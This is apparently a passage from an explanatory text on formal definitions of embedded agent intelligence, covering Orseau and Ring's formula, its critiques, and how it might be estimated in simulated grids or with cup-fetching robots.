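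The utility function u has to depend on whether a person has received a cup, and working that out from the raw state of the world requires a map like G. If nothing restricts the choice of u, every allowed program is the best one for some utility function, because u can be 1 whenever the history begins with that program and 0 otherwise. The Legg–Hutter sum includes many different goals, but Orseau and Ring's formula uses one utility function at a time, so V(π_1) measures how well a program serves that one goal. A measure of general ability would need a weighted average over many. Hibbard praises the framework because it can express any way of embedding an agent, but concludes for the same reason that it isn't the basis of a solution. Wyeth and Hutter likewise think that it captures every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

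Researchers could still use the formula in a small simulated world, where the simulator supplies ρ. They could put a pattern into 1,000 randomly filled grids and count how often its heart survived for a set time, which would give the survival rate to within about three percentage points. Finding the best pattern would be much harder, because a ten-by-ten square of cells has 2^100 possible starting patterns, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

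For a physical robot, the world can take the place of ρ. An examiner could leave several robots in real kitchens for a month and count the cups they delivered, without excluding days lost to flat batteries and failed updates. The result would measure competence only for the goal and the kinds of kitchen the examiner chose.
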